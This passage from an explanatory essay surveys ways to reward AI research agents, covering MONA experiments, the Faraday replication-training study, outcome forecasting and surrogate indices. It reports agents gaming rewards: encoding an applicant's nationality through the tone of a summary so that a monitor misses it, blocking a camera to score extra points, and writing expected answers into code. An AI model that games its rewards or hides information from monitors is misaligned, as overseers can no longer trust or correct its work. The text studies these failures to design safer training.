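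In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the agent to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It summarized identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The agent trained with MONA didn't use nationality, and scored about as well as an agent can without it.

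The third was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode after the first block, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view and push in a second one. Agents trained to look far ahead did this, but MONA's agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval noisier, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task.

The most important result for research systems comes from the loan task, where Farquhar and colleagues approved a summary according to how well a fixed copy of the model did when using it. The agent again learned to pass on the nationality through the summary's tone, so approval has to come from a judgement made before anyone sees the outcome. In AI research, though, the obvious way to judge a step is to run the experiment and look. A laboratory could still count a trial's result as the immediate reward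 for the step that produced it, but MONA does not protect against a trick that fits within that step.

MONA also gives up some performance. An agent won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, even an excellent one. The researchers' example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a mistake until it helped win the game. The first two experiments understate this loss because their rewards were faulty by design. With an accurate reward, ordinary training would have the advantage. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for future ones whose tricks people can't detect.

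The agent also still has an incentive to impress the overseer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that tasks that involve predicting people make learned optimizers more likely, and winning an overseer's approval is such a task. Selection could also undo MONA's protection. The learners in the cooperation game ignored all future rewards, as MONA's agents do, yet the outer loop led them to invest in the future. A laboratory that trained several systems with MONA and kept the one that led to the best successor might get the same effect. None of MONA's three environments includes such an outer loop.

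### Rewarding faithful replication

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, by Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) at the company Inherent, uses published papers as training tasks. The team removed a results figure from each paper and asked an agent to reproduce the finding within an hour on a seventh of an H200 chip. They made 242 training tasks from machine-learning papers and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The agent they trained, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger coding model.

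Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a scoring guide for each task without seeing the missing figure, and Faraday never saw the guide. GPT-5.5 then had ten minutes to inspect Faraday's work, optionally rerun the code, and compare the result with the original figure. The reward was the average of GPT-5.5's scores for visual match, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of computing power, and scientific integrity.

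The judge also divided the credit for a run among its turns (one turn is one response by the agent). If turn k has nₖ tokens and weight uₖ, the weights satisfy

Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

so credit moves between turns without changing the total. In a run with two turns of equal length, the judge might give the decisive one 1.5 and the routine one 0.5. When the team switched off this division late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 updates. But the first 489 updates had used equal credit, so the experiment shows that the weights kept the later stages stable, not that training needs them from the start.

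The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 per cent of the training tasks and 60 per cent of the test tasks. The same judge had supplied Faraday's reward, so it matters a lot whether its scores agree with people's. On ten tasks chosen because this judge and a simpler one disagreed, its rankings correlated only weakly with those of human experts (Kendall's τ of 0.19). The judge and the experts put about 60 per cent of pairs in the same order, while two experts agreed on about 65 per cent. In a separate comparison, experts ranked Faraday's work above both competitors' in 29 of 41 cases, but the team had picked cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday.

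Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole run afterwards gives an agent fewer opportunities for gaming than a fixed test does, because the agent can't know exactly what the judge will examine. They report that Faraday more often carried out the experiment a paper described, whereas other agents wrote the expected answer into the code. These examples came from the runs with the largest score differences. The judge sees the outcome before it assigns credit, so a trick spread over several turns would still earn reward if the judge missed it.

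Replication tasks give the system no direct reason to care about its successors, because each task ends within an hour and concerns an existing paper. But the team chose varied tasks to teach general research skill, and the test results suggest this partly worked. Hubinger and colleagues argue that task variety also makes a learned optimizer more likely. Replication tasks also can't reward a discovery, because the judge relies on a known result.

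### Predicting the outcome

A laboratory could instead train a model on past proposals and their results, then use its forecasts as rewards. Each forecast would take seconds, and unlike replication, this method could reward new ideas. If the model sees only the proposal, it can also serve as the overseer in MONA.

Experts find such forecasts difficult. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas about language models, 19 from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each project took about 100 hours. Expert reviewers scored the ideas beforehand, and other reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores for effectiveness, out of 10:

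| Source of idea | Expected, before the work | Judged, after the work |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI agent | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, though the AI ideas' lower final scores could be due to chance. On most measures, scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated. A predictor trained to imitate the first reviewers would have rewarded the AI's way of writing proposals more than the value of its ideas. The AI model is old, so the study is weak evidence of how good current systems' ideas are, but a newer system may be even better at making a weak idea sound promising.

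A predictor trained on actual results doesn't copy the reviewers' errors, but its forecasts are reliable only for proposals like those in its training data. A system rewarded for high forecasts will learn to propose whatever the predictor overrates, and many of those proposals will be unlike the training data. The laboratory would have to keep testing some of the highly rated proposals and retraining the predictor on the results.

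### A surrogate index for the successor

Economists often have to estimate a long-term effect before it happens, such as what a job-training programme does to people's earnings many years later. Susan Athey and her co-authors proposed the surrogate index for this in 2019. It combines several early outcomes S into a forecast of the late outcome Y. Researchers first use older data to estimate

h(s) = the average of Y when S = s

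and then estimate the programme's long-term effect as the average of h(S) with the programme minus the average without it.

The main assumption is that the programme affects later earnings only through the early outcomes, so two people with the same early outcomes must have the same expected later earnings, whether or not they took part. The relationship between early outcomes and later earnings must also be the same in the older data as in the new experiment.

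For a research contribution, S could be the loss in small trials, its trend across model sizes and a few benchmark scores. The assumption fails if a change has effects that appear only in large models, as the effects of switching to Chinchilla scaling mostly did. It also fails if an agent improves the early measurements in a way that doesn't help the successor. Suppose past changes kept 60 per cent of their small-trial gain in larger models. A leak of future tokens that lowers the small trial's loss by 0.002 would then earn credit for 0.0012, even though it doesn't improve the successor at all. The old data won't reveal this problem if nobody was trying to raise the index when it was collected.

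Fitting the index is difficult too, because the laboratory never measures what one contribution adds to the full-size model. It could instead use the 50-billion-parameter trial as the late outcome. Testing 100 changes separately at that size, with one shared baseline, would take about 21 million chip-hours, or 15 per cent of the compute used in the final pre-training run. Even if the small-trial gains were measured perfectly, the estimate of 60 per cent would have a standard error of about 26 percentage points, given the spread of true gains and the seed noise assumed earlier.

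The laboratory also has to decide how often to update the index. If it never does, a research system can keep exploiting the same errors. If it adjusts the weights after each successor, the successor's results influence the reward again, but only through a few weights shared by all contributions, so a single agent has little direct reason to plan for its successor. However, a system that persists through several updates could affect the weights the laboratory later uses to judge it, and short training episodes alone don't rule out that training will select for this behavior.
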